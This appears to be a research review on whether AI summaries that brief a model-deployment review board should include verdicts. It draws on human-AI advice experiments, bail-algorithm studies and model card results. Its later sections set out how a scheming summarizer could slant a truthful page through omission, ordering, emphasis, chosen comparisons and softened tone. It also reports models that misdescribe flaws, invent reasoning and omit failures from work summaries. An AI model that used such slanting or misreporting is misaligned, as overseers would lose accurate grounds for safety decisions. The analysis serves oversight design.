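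### Instructions and warnings

A summarizer barred from writing "approve" could still write "low risk". *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a similar change of wording matters. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

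The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants got no AI advice. The others got advice from a language model that was either even-handed or deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model favored calling the police, some participants read the instruction "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others read that the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence".

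These two lines had very different effects, although a rational reader would treat them as equivalent. They come from the same model output, and the participants knew that a risk of violence was the only reason to call the police. The next table gives odds ratios for calling the police when the model suggested it. An odds ratio of 3 means that someone who would otherwise call the police half the time does so 75% of the time, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

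| | Instruction, even-handed AI | Instruction, biased AI | Flag, even-handed AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 (n.s.) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 (n.s.) | 0.99 (n.s.) |

(The mark "n.s." means not statistically distinguishable from 1.)

The biased model's instructions also biased participants' decisions. Among clinicians who received them, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times as high when the summary identified the man as Muslim. Among non-experts, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. Participants who had no AI or who saw flags from the biased model showed no significant bias of this kind.

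This is good evidence that telling people what to do influences them more than telling them what the AI has noticed. For clinicians with the biased model, the 95% confidence intervals for following the two kinds of advice don't overlap (1.81 to 4.40 for instructions, 0.57 to 1.33 for flags). The evidence on prejudice is weaker, since the intervals overlap in three of the four comparisons, all but the one for how non-experts treated Muslim men.

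But clinicians also followed good advice less when it came as a flag. For the even-handed model, the odds ratios were 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for flags. Adam and colleagues measured whether decisions varied with race and religion but had no correct answers to compare those decisions with, so their results don't show which wording led to better decisions overall.

The two groups also differed in more than the wording they saw. When the model favored medical help, one group read a recommendation to send it, while the other saw no flag, and a missing flag is easy to overlook. A flag for violence is also already a conclusion about the man. An evidence-only briefing would have pointed to the details of the call that suggested violence and left the participant to judge them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a developer that replaces "do not approve" with "flagged for deceptive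 behavior" than to one that removes conclusions entirely.

### A case in which recommendations helped

Results from emergency medicine are more favorable to verdicts. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 12 simulated trauma cases, based on real ones from a children's hospital, to 35 physicians and other medical providers. Participants had about two minutes per case to decide on several interventions, and the researchers analyzed the decisions about two of these, blood transfusion and neurosurgery. Technical problems made one person's answers unusable, which left 816 decisions.

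Each participant handled three cases with no AI. In another three, a display collected the important findings as a narrator reported them. In the remaining six, the same display also showed recommendations at the end. Of the twelve recommendations each participant received, nine were right and three were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high as with no support, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Comparing the two displays isolates the effect of the recommendations. Adding them to the information gave an odds ratio of 1.44, which was not significant (p = 0.15). The study therefore shows that information and recommendations together improved decisions, but it does not establish whether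 the recommendations improved on the information alone.

Wrong recommendations did little damage. The recommendation was wrong for 102 decisions, and in 31 of these the participant moved on before it appeared. In another 31, the participant had already chosen the right answer when the wrong recommendation appeared, and switched to the wrong answer only twice. In another 12, the participant answered only after the wrong recommendation appeared, and half of those answers were right.

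Correct recommendations didn't change many minds either. After seeing one, participants with a wrong answer corrected it 15 times and kept it 51 times. Most had decided while the narrator was still talking, so they treated the recommendation as a check on that decision. A board that reads "recommend approval" at the end of a one-page summary usually hasn't decided yet. The experiment therefore resembles a test of delayed verdicts, a procedure with its own literature, more than a test of an ordinary briefing.

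The timing also raises a doubt about the main result. Among the answers that participants settled on during the narration, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information only, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. Too few people changed their answers afterward to account for the gap, so chance or differences between the cases may have produced part of the apparent benefit. The recommendations also appeared alongside predictions of the patient's risk, and the study can't separate their effects.

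The participants' comments suggest that a real workplace could differ from the experiment. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations, but others worried about the legal consequences of overriding an AI. One surgical resident said that a junior doctor "may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". A deployment board would face similar pressure if the summarizer's verdict went on record and the board had to explain why it disagreed.

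### Evidence that readers can open

An evidence-only briefing is of little use if nobody examines the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims to check. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open two source documents. The researchers varied only the explanation. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw none. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

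Participants used the prediction on 73% of the claims where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong. The rate for wrong predictions ranged from 32% to 39% across the three groups, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. In free-text answers, several participants said they had caught errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

Warren and colleagues showed everyone the AI's verdict, so their experiment can't measure how much the verdict influenced decisions. It also gives no baseline for over-reliance, because nobody worked without the AI. The 36% can't be compared with the much higher error rates in the tutoring study, where participants had to commit to an answer and couldn't choose more research. That option is realistic, though, since a board can delay a release and ask for more tests.

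The results on reading behavior are more useful to a developer. Sixty-four percent of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people followed only about 10% to 28% of them. The higher rate is probably because the documents were in the same window. But participants seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the reading. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Participants who trusted the AI more also relied less on the evidence. If a summarizer explains its findings well, a board may be less likely to open the score files, even when they are one click away.

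### Lower standards of proof

People can be equally accurate with and without a verdict and still make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this in an experiment with 290 participants. Participants decided whether a set of 16 words, some of them misleading, contained a particular theme. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups saw its yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group explored the evidence without any recommendation.

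Benk and Miller analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two things that accuracy combines. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, is how well a person distinguishes true cases from false ones. The *criterion*, $c$, is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Let $H$ be the share of true cases to which someone says yes and $F$ the share of false cases, and let $Z$ convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

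$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people's criterion was lower than in the group with no AI by 0.19 when the AI gave a bare recommendation, 0.21 when it gave a recommendation and exploration tools, and 0.34 when it gave a recommendation and an explanation. When the AI gave no recommendation, the criterion was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on their criterion. This is some reason to doubt that expertise would protect a board, though these participants were laypeople.

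For example, someone with a criterion of 1.16, about the baseline in the study, and a sensitivity of 1 would say yes to 5% of false cases and 25% of true ones. If their criterion fell by 0.34, they would say yes to 9% of false cases and 37% of true ones. They would make almost twice as many false positives but miss fewer true cases, so their overall accuracy needn't fall.

A lower criterion would lead a board to make more false approvals if "yes" means that the model is safe to release, but would make the board more cautious if "yes" means that the model has a serious problem. The case against recommendations is also less firm than the title suggests. The fairest comparison is between the two groups that explored the evidence, whose criteria fell by 0.21 with a recommendation and 0.09 without one. That gap is only about twice the standard error of either estimate, and the paper doesn't report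 a test of it. The people without a recommendation also took longer, 48.5 seconds per item against 28.9 for those with only a recommendation.

Two earlier experiments tested withholding the recommendation, and only one found a benefit. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence for and against each option were more accurate and over-relied less than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they were slightly more likely to reject the AI's conclusion when it was right. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated whether four people earned more than the median income. Separate groups saw a recommendation, the evidence, both, neither, or evidence only on request. Evidence on request did not significantly improve the estimates, and people engaged with it only superficially.

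The income study has nearly the ideal design for measuring leverage, because people see the same evidence with or without a recommendation. But its main measure is average accuracy, which combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Kornowicz also points to differences from the earlier experiment, in which people classified house prices from six features and saw some evidence by default. His participants had 20 features for each person they assessed and saw no evidence unless they asked for it.

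### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the AI was right. A verdict can improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching the AI's errors, so a study's overall result depends on the mix of cases. The first table above makes it possible to estimate where the balance lies. Compared with quotations alone, the version with reasoning and verdicts gained 6.7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share $r$ of cases, the fuller version gives more correct answers overall only if

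$$6.7\,r > 19\,(1-r)$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 74%. On the hard sentences that Jain and colleagues studied, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and quotations alone came out ahead. They report that on sentences where the AI was more confident, and more often right, some of the versions with conclusions did better than quotations alone. The recommendations in the trauma experiment were right 75% of the time, almost exactly at the break-even point, and the two displays there didn't differ significantly. That match could be a coincidence, because the tasks have little in common.

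The evidence also differed in how much new information it gave people. The fact-checking assistant found web pages that the raters might never have found on their own. The trauma display mostly repeated what the narrator had just said, so it unsurprisingly added little without a recommendation. A one-page safety briefing is more like the web pages, because the board hasn't read the forty results and learns about them from the briefing.

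The experiments differ in a third way: when people saw the verdict and how much effort they had already put in. The trauma providers had usually decided before they saw the recommendation, and they rarely changed their minds because of wrong advice. The tutoring participants saw the label immediately, spent a few seconds on each item, and followed wrong labels much of the time. Expertise alone doesn't explain this difference, because the clinicians in the hotline experiment followed a biased AI's instructions as readily as an unbiased one's.

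For a developer worried about scheming, the relevant measure is accuracy when the AI's advice is wrong, rather than average accuracy, because a summarizer scheming for approval gives the wrong verdict every time it assesses an unsafe model ($r$ is 0). When the advice was wrong, seeing the verdict before deciding did harm in the fact-checking and tutoring experiments, and a biased AI's instructions distorted the hotline decisions. That supports the leverage claim, at least when the verdict comes with reasons. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the fact-checking experiment's figure of about ten points is an indirect estimate from individuals judging single sentences. A board that discusses a decision for days might or might not be more resistant.

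### Advisers with no strategy

None of these experiments used an adviser that chose its evidence strategically. The fact-checking assistant had learned from human examples to find the most relevant quotations, and a program checked that each one was verbatim. The researchers controlled the trauma display, and they supplied both source documents in the experiment where participants could open the evidence. The hotline AI was deliberately biased, but the bias affected only its advice, and users still read a full, unaltered summary of the call.

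The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding a verdict to an otherwise fixed page, not the effect of a rule that allows or forbids verdicts. The most encouraging result for evidence-only briefings is that quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong, but this depends heavily on the AI not choosing them strategically. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's quotations may have been sound even when its verdict was mistaken, in which case withholding the verdict removed the error and kept the useful quotations. A scheming summarizer would select quotations that led readers to the conclusion it wanted, and withholding its verdict would leave those quotations in place.

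## Field evidence from courts that receive algorithmic recommendations

Most participants in these experiments lost at most a bonus when they were wrong. Judges who set bail have more at stake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge, and an elected judge may lose office.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant has to put up money to go free before trial. Many courts give the judge a *risk score*, an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Some courts also give a recommendation, such as release without payment. The score is like the findings in a safety briefing, and the recommendation is like the verdict. Courts often introduce both at once, so it is hard to tell which one changes judges' decisions.

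### Kentucky's natural experiment

Kentucky courts received the scores first and the recommendations later. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this sequence to isolate the effect of the recommendations.

From March 2011, the state scored each defendant from 0 to 24 with a checklist, mostly about criminal history. A court officer phoned a judge within a day of the booking and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The officer could also say whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but didn't give the exact score. The judge decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer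 a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to pay rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, relative to the change among high-risk defendants.

For close cases, she looked at the boundary between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the boundary than just above it. Part of that gap came from other differences, because defendants just above the boundary were also labeled "high" and more often had felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

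This may still be slightly too high. The law also made it compulsory to discuss risk levels, so some judges may have started hearing them at the same time as the recommendations. Albright estimated how many from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants just above the high-risk boundary, so this is an increase of 30–40%. (An earlier draft by Albright (2024) put it at 50%.)

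She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label gave the judge almost no new information. The waiver rate in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is probably the best evidence that the recommendation did more than convey information about the defendant.

Judges remained free to disagree with the recommendations. Even after the law, they required money bail from roughly half of the defendants recommended for release without it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have raised it by 37. This increase is smaller than Albright's 15 points partly because it counts releases rather than waivers of money bail. Some defendants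 can afford bail, so many of those who received a waiver would probably have got out anyway. Albright's main results cover what judges decided, not what defendants did next, so they don't show whether judges made more mistakes.

### Cover for blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made one kind of mistake less costly to the judge. In her model, a judge requires money when

$$P_m\,c_m > P_d\,c_d$$

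Here $P_m$ is the chance that the defendant will reoffend or miss court if released without payment, and $c_m$ is the blame the judge would then face. $P_d$ is the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, and $c_d$ is how bad that outcome is for the judge. A recommendation to release leaves $P_m$ unchanged but lowers $c_m$, because the judge can say that the legislature recommended it. The judge then requires payment in fewer cases.

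Judges are also more likely to be blamed for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly jailing one. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that people can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. This gives judges a reason to be too strict, which the recommendation partly offsets.

Albright gives some anecdotes in support. Judges in New York City routinely said that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. So officials may be blamed less for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation than if they didn't.

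*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a more systematic study, finds that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct changed little. We'd expect this if following the algorithm makes a decision easier to defend. But judges may simply get harsher before elections, which would also lead them to follow more recommendations to detain.

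The Kentucky results fit the blame explanation but don't rule out others. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's view of money bail, or disliked having to give a reason. They may also have inferred that "moderate" meant less risk than they had assumed, although this wouldn't explain the effect on misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors. In an abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly as "changing the cost of certain decisions". The evidence that recommendations influence judges is much stronger than the evidence about why they do.

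### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to show the opposite. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff gave the judge a printout in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. The printout showed three risk scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes gave more information.

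In the first year's 1,891 cases, the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but it did change decisions in both directions. Staff calculated the recommendation in every case, so the judge's decision can be compared with it even when the judge didn't see it. The percentages below come from counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see the printout | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
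|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, a drop of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). When they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

The Dane County and Kentucky results conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the printout moved decisions by about 3 points when it recommended a signature bond and about 8 when it recommended cash bail. In Kentucky, the recommendation added about 5 or 6 points in close cases. The overall balance between release and cash bail barely changed in Dane County because the recommendations pushed some decisions toward release and others toward cash bail, while Kentucky's all pushed toward release. However, the Dane County trial can't separate the recommendation's effect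 from that of the scores, because both were on the same printout.

A hearing described by PBS Wisconsin shows how this can happen in a marginal case. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defense wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", the algorithm used in the trial.

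Whether the printout improved decisions is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solve this by using the random assignment. The share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond should be the same with and without the printout. That share has two parts:

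$$\text{would behave} = \text{signature bond, behaved} + \text{cash bail, would have behaved}$$

Researchers can observe the first part, the share of people who got a signature bond and did not offend. The two parts have the same total with or without the printout, so if the first is one point higher with the printout, the second, needless cash bail, must be one point lower. The change in total mistakes is the change in needless cash bail plus the change in the share of people who got a signature bond and then offended.

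The trial showed no significant improvement. The algorithm alone made worse decisions than the judge, mainly by recommending needless cash bail, so agreeing with it more often was unlikely to help. But the data are interim, and a simple comparison of the published counts for new crimes has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

### Shared blame on a review board

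A review board could respond to blame in the same way as a judge. Suppose its members think a new model has a chance $q$ of being unsafe. Approving an unsafe model would cost them $B$, and delaying the release would cost them $D$. They approve if

$$q\,B < D$$

If $D$ is 1 and $B$ is 10, the board approves when it is at least 90% confident the model is safe. Suppose a recommendation to approve halves the penalty for a wrong approval, because members can say they followed the recommendation. $B$ falls to 5, and the board needs only 80% confidence. In the earlier example, where 30 models in 100 are safe and the summarizer commits to a rule in advance, this raises the maximum number of false approvals from 3.3 to 7.5.

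This can happen even if the board judges all the evidence correctly and believes that the verdict contains no information, as long as other people would accept the verdict as an excuse. In the theory of cheap talk, such a verdict would have no effect, but the theory assumes that a message doesn't change what the receiver gains or loses from each decision.

A release date increases the pressure because delay is more disruptive once customers are waiting and staff have planned the launch. If the summary recommends approval, a member who votes to wait also has to explain why.

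The size of the effect depends on how much the members care about blame relative to harm to the public, because a recommendation can reduce their share of the blame but not the harm. If concern for the public makes up 8 of the 10 units of $B$ and blame the other 2, halving the blame lowers the required confidence from 90% to about 89%.

Fear of blame can also make an honest verdict more useful. A worried member can cite "do not approve" to argue for a delay, and approval becomes much harder to defend if something goes wrong later.

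### How a review board differs from a court

The judge in Dane County had a police account that didn't come from the algorithm. A board that reads only the summary gets its findings and its verdict from the same source, so it is less able to notice a bad recommendation. Kentucky's judges were more like the board, because they relied on an officer's description over the phone. But the recommendation they received followed automatically from a risk level that most of them already knew. A summarizer's verdict might reflect the twenty-eight test results that the summary omits, which gives the board a better reason to follow it. Both differences suggest that a verdict could influence a board more than a judge.

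Judges also handle thousands of similar cases and learn how some of them turn out, so they may discover when the algorithm is unreliable. A company makes far fewer deployment decisions. But Kentucky's judges had only minutes for each case, while a board can spend days on one model and ask for more tests. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

The bail algorithms had no motives. Kentucky's legislature made a policy choice to set the cutoff at 14 points for every defendant, when a cutoff of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A scheming summarizer could secretly apply a lower standard to a model it favored. The court studies can't show how people respond to an adviser they suspect of this, and a suspicious board might discount the verdict heavily. The studies do show that accountable people can follow wrong recommendations. Albright cites research by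 Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which clerical errors made some recommended sentences too high or too low, and those errors affected the sentences judges imposed.

Kentucky's judges rarely waived money bail for defendants near the high-risk boundary, so a recommendation to release could change many of their decisions. A company with a launch planned, by contrast, may already be inclined to approve, in which case a recommendation to approve could change fewer decisions.

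Finally, an elected legislature gives decision-makers better protection from blame than a company's own software does. If a released model causes serious harm, the public may not accept an AI system's recommendation as an excuse, and may blame the company more for relying on it. The excuse would probably work better inside the company, where a manager can tell colleagues that the usual review recommended approval.

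## What a summarizer can do without a verdict

Removing the verdict would take away that excuse, but the summarizer would still write the page. A ban on verdicts reduces false approvals only if a scheming summarizer's best page without a verdict persuades fewer boards than its best page with one. In the earlier invented examples, a ban reduced false approvals in one case and increased them in the other. To tell which case is more realistic, a developer would need to know how strongly a slanted page affects its readers and how often models write one.

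### How to slant a true page

Suppose the summarizer is scheming to get the unsafe model approved but isn't allowed to recommend approval. If it has forty results and room for only twelve, it can make the model look safer by choosing which ones to include, without writing a false sentence.

| Means | Candid page | Slanted page |
|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | All three worrying results | Only the side task, because the others "did not fit" |
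| Order | Worrying results first | Worrying results tenth, eleventh and twelfth |
| Emphasis | Three sentences on the weapons score, one on the routine tests | A paragraph on the routine tests, half a sentence on the weapons score |
| Choice of comparison | "Completed the side task unnoticed in 9 of 50 trials" | "No unnoticed completion in 82% of trials" |
| Tone | "Deleted a log that recorded its own mistake" | "Removed a log file during the task" |

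Omission is probably the most powerful of these, because the others leave at least part of the fact in the summary for a careful reader to weigh. A rational board can correct for missing results only if it knows which tests the developer ran.

Omission is also easy to excuse. If a summarizer picked twelve of the forty results at random, it would include all three worrying ones only about 2% of the time and none of them about 33% of the time. A page without them could therefore come from a careless summarizer as well as a scheming one.

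The summarizer can also leave out the worrying part of a result. For example, it could write "The model scored low on a test of weapons knowledge," which is true of one version of the test and sounds reassuring, without mentioning that the score fell when the prompt said high scores would delay release.

A summarizer can misplace emphasis without intending to. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews, because summarizers look for common themes and fake reviews resemble each other more than real ones do. In the deployment example, the thirty-seven unremarkable results probably have a lot in common, while each worrying result is a different kind of problem. Even an honest summarizer would give the worrying results too little space if it focused on whatever came up most often.

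Choosing a comparison gives the summarizer a lot of freedom, because almost any number is low compared with something. The model in the example completed its side task unnoticed in 18% of trials. If the attempts are independent, a model that tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.82^{10} \approx 0.86$$

So "82% of trials" and "86% within ten attempts" describe the same result, and a board would react to them very differently.

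A summarizer would face the same choice with real results. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a test in which models try to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.8 succeeded just over 1% of the time, more often than the older Opus 4.6. When the monitor could not, it succeeded 12% of the time, less often than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published all of this, but a one-page briefing might have room for only one number and one comparison, and the summarizer would pick them.

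A summarizer can disclose a defect but make it sound minor. In another of Anthropic's tests, an existing script counted missing ages as zero, which affected two of the 42 records in a dataset. Opus 4.8 fixed the script and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called this a "convention", though it did mention that they lowered the results and offered to change the script. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was generally more likely than Opus 4.8 to describe such flaws as deliberate choices.

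Hotel reviews suggest that AI summaries can soften bad news most when the news is worst. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, compares AI summaries of hotel reviews with the reviews themselves. On average, the summaries scored 0.23 higher on a measure of positive sentiment, and for low-quality hotels they scored up to 0.45 higher. If safety summaries had the same bias, they would understate the risk most for the most dangerous models.

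### What slanted summaries do to readers

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measures slant in AI summaries. Language models summarized texts such as product reviews, and another model labeled each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original text's in 26.42% of cases.

They also measured the effect of order by splitting each source text into thirds and calculating how similar the summary was to each. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the beginning of the text than to the middle. The order in which a summarizer receives the forty results could therefore affect which ones it includes. If another AI system prepares those files, it could slant the briefing by choosing their order, without writing any of the briefing itself.

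A changed label isn't always a distortion. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues give the example of a customer who praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and finally returns it. The classifier called the review neutral and the summary negative, which counts as a framing change. But the summary seems fair, since the customer did return the tablet.

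The earlier version also shows that the models had no general tendency to make texts sound more positive. When they changed the tone of a product review, they most often shifted it from positive to neutral. With news interviews, about 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative text neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative. The shift from negative to neutral is more worrying for a safety briefing, because a reader could mistake a serious finding for a routine one.

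The researchers then tested the effect on people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. (The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. In relative terms they were about 62% more likely.)

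This is a large effect, and it came from summaries that didn't recommend buying. The verdicts in the fact-checking experiment seem to have added only about ten points of error. But this comparison favors the summaries, because the researchers deliberately picked ones with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version, only about 2% to 4% of each model's review summaries turned a negative review positive or the reverse. The 32 points are therefore weak evidence about ordinary summaries. They are more relevant to a schemer, which would choose its slant deliberately, although a board would read a safety briefing more critically than a shopper reads a review summary.

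The researchers tried 18 methods to fix the problem, and none worked for every model and task. One was to tell the model to be an unbiased summarizer that didn't omit anything or alter the sentiment. This made almost no difference for Llama-3-8B, whose rate of framing changes went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews.

Another method gave each third of the source text an equal share of the summary. The summaries then covered the whole text better, but the percentage of summaries that favored the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. The models in these tests were small or old. A current model would probably follow such instructions better, but a scheming one would follow them only when doing so served its goals.

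### Deceptive explanations

An evidence-only briefing may still explain its findings, and explanations can mislead more than labels do. Danry and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, with 1,192 people who made 20 judgments each. An AI's false label was more persuasive with a deceptive explanation than without one. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps because a deceiver isn't limited to the real reason and can pick whichever sounds best.

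In the deployment example, the summarizer might write that the model's weapons score fell "because the longer prompt confused it". This is a claim about a cause, which the developer can't refute with the score file. A developer that removed "recommend approval" but kept this sentence might be keeping the more persuasive of the two.

However, Danry and colleagues compared false classifications with and without explanations, so their study doesn't show what a deceptive explanation does without a classification. The fact-checking experiment gives a rough idea. On sentences the AI misjudged, its reasoning alone did between a quarter and a half as much harm as its reasoning and verdicts together, though the effect of reasoning alone was not statistically significant. The AI was also mistaken rather than deceptive, so its reasoning wasn't designed to persuade.

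Models sometimes invent explanations even when they don't appear to be scheming. Anthropic found examples when it reviewed the training of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In one, the model was given a puzzle about folding a cube and guessed in its private reasoning that the "typical answer" was B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked. A reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect a guess. Most of the similar cases involved mathematics.

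### Covert and open persuasion

Evidence from politics gives more support to a ban on verdicts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

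Other experiments also find that open persuasion by AI works. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Telling people they are reading AI output doesn't seem to protect them either. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 points regardless of whether a label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, although most participants believed the label.

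If a verdict is open influence and a slanted summary is covert influence, these results favor banning verdicts, because the ban would leave a schemer with covert influence, the much weaker method. But the results are about political opinion, which is an imperfect stand-in for a safety decision.

The covert chatbot had to compete with the views people usually already have about economic policy and with what they hear from friends, newspapers and politicians. A board, however, may have no opinion of a new model until it reads the briefing, which may be its only source.

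The two kinds of conversation differed in focus as well as openness. The open conversation was about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. Part of the gap between 1 and 21 points may therefore reflect how much argument people received. A safety briefing is entirely about the decision, so a summarizer can use the whole briefing to slant it.

In an openly persuasive conversation, the persuader can give reasons and answer objections, so the conversation is more like the explanations on an evidence-only page than like a one-line "recommend approval". A developer that took the 21 points seriously would have to restrict the summarizer's arguments as well as its verdict.

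Finally, the chatbot argued for a view but didn't control which facts its users could find, because they could look up the policy elsewhere. The board can't look up a test result if it doesn't know that the test took place.

A small effect can also matter more in a yes-or-no decision than in a survey. Suppose a board needs to be 50% confident to approve, and in close cases its confidence is spread evenly between 40% and 60%. A nudge of 21 points would win approval in all of those cases. The covert method's one-point nudge would be far weaker, but it would still change the decision in 5% of them.

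### How often current models leave out bad news

A schemer would hide its slanting, so the available measurements mostly concern ordinary dishonesty. The most relevant one tests how models summarize coding work. Anthropic takes a record of a coding session that partly failed, for example because some tests didn't pass or a requested feature was missing. It then asks the model to summarize the work, without asking whether anything went wrong and sometimes with an encouraging remark such as "Looks like you did a great job!" The model fails if it doesn't mention the important problems, so the test measures selective omission directly.

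Opus 4.8 failed 3.7% of the time, and Mythos Preview 27.6%. Anthropic calls this a five-fold improvement, but the figures imply more than seven-fold. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a "small regression" from Opus 4.8 and says that earlier models were dishonest more than half the time. Since Mythos Preview failed only 27.6% of the time, that can't be true of every earlier model unless the test changed. The exact rates are in a chart, and Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card on its blog, gives three of them. These fit Anthropic's description, and the one for Opus 4.8 matches the earlier card.

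| Model | Misleading summaries of failed coding sessions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 27.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

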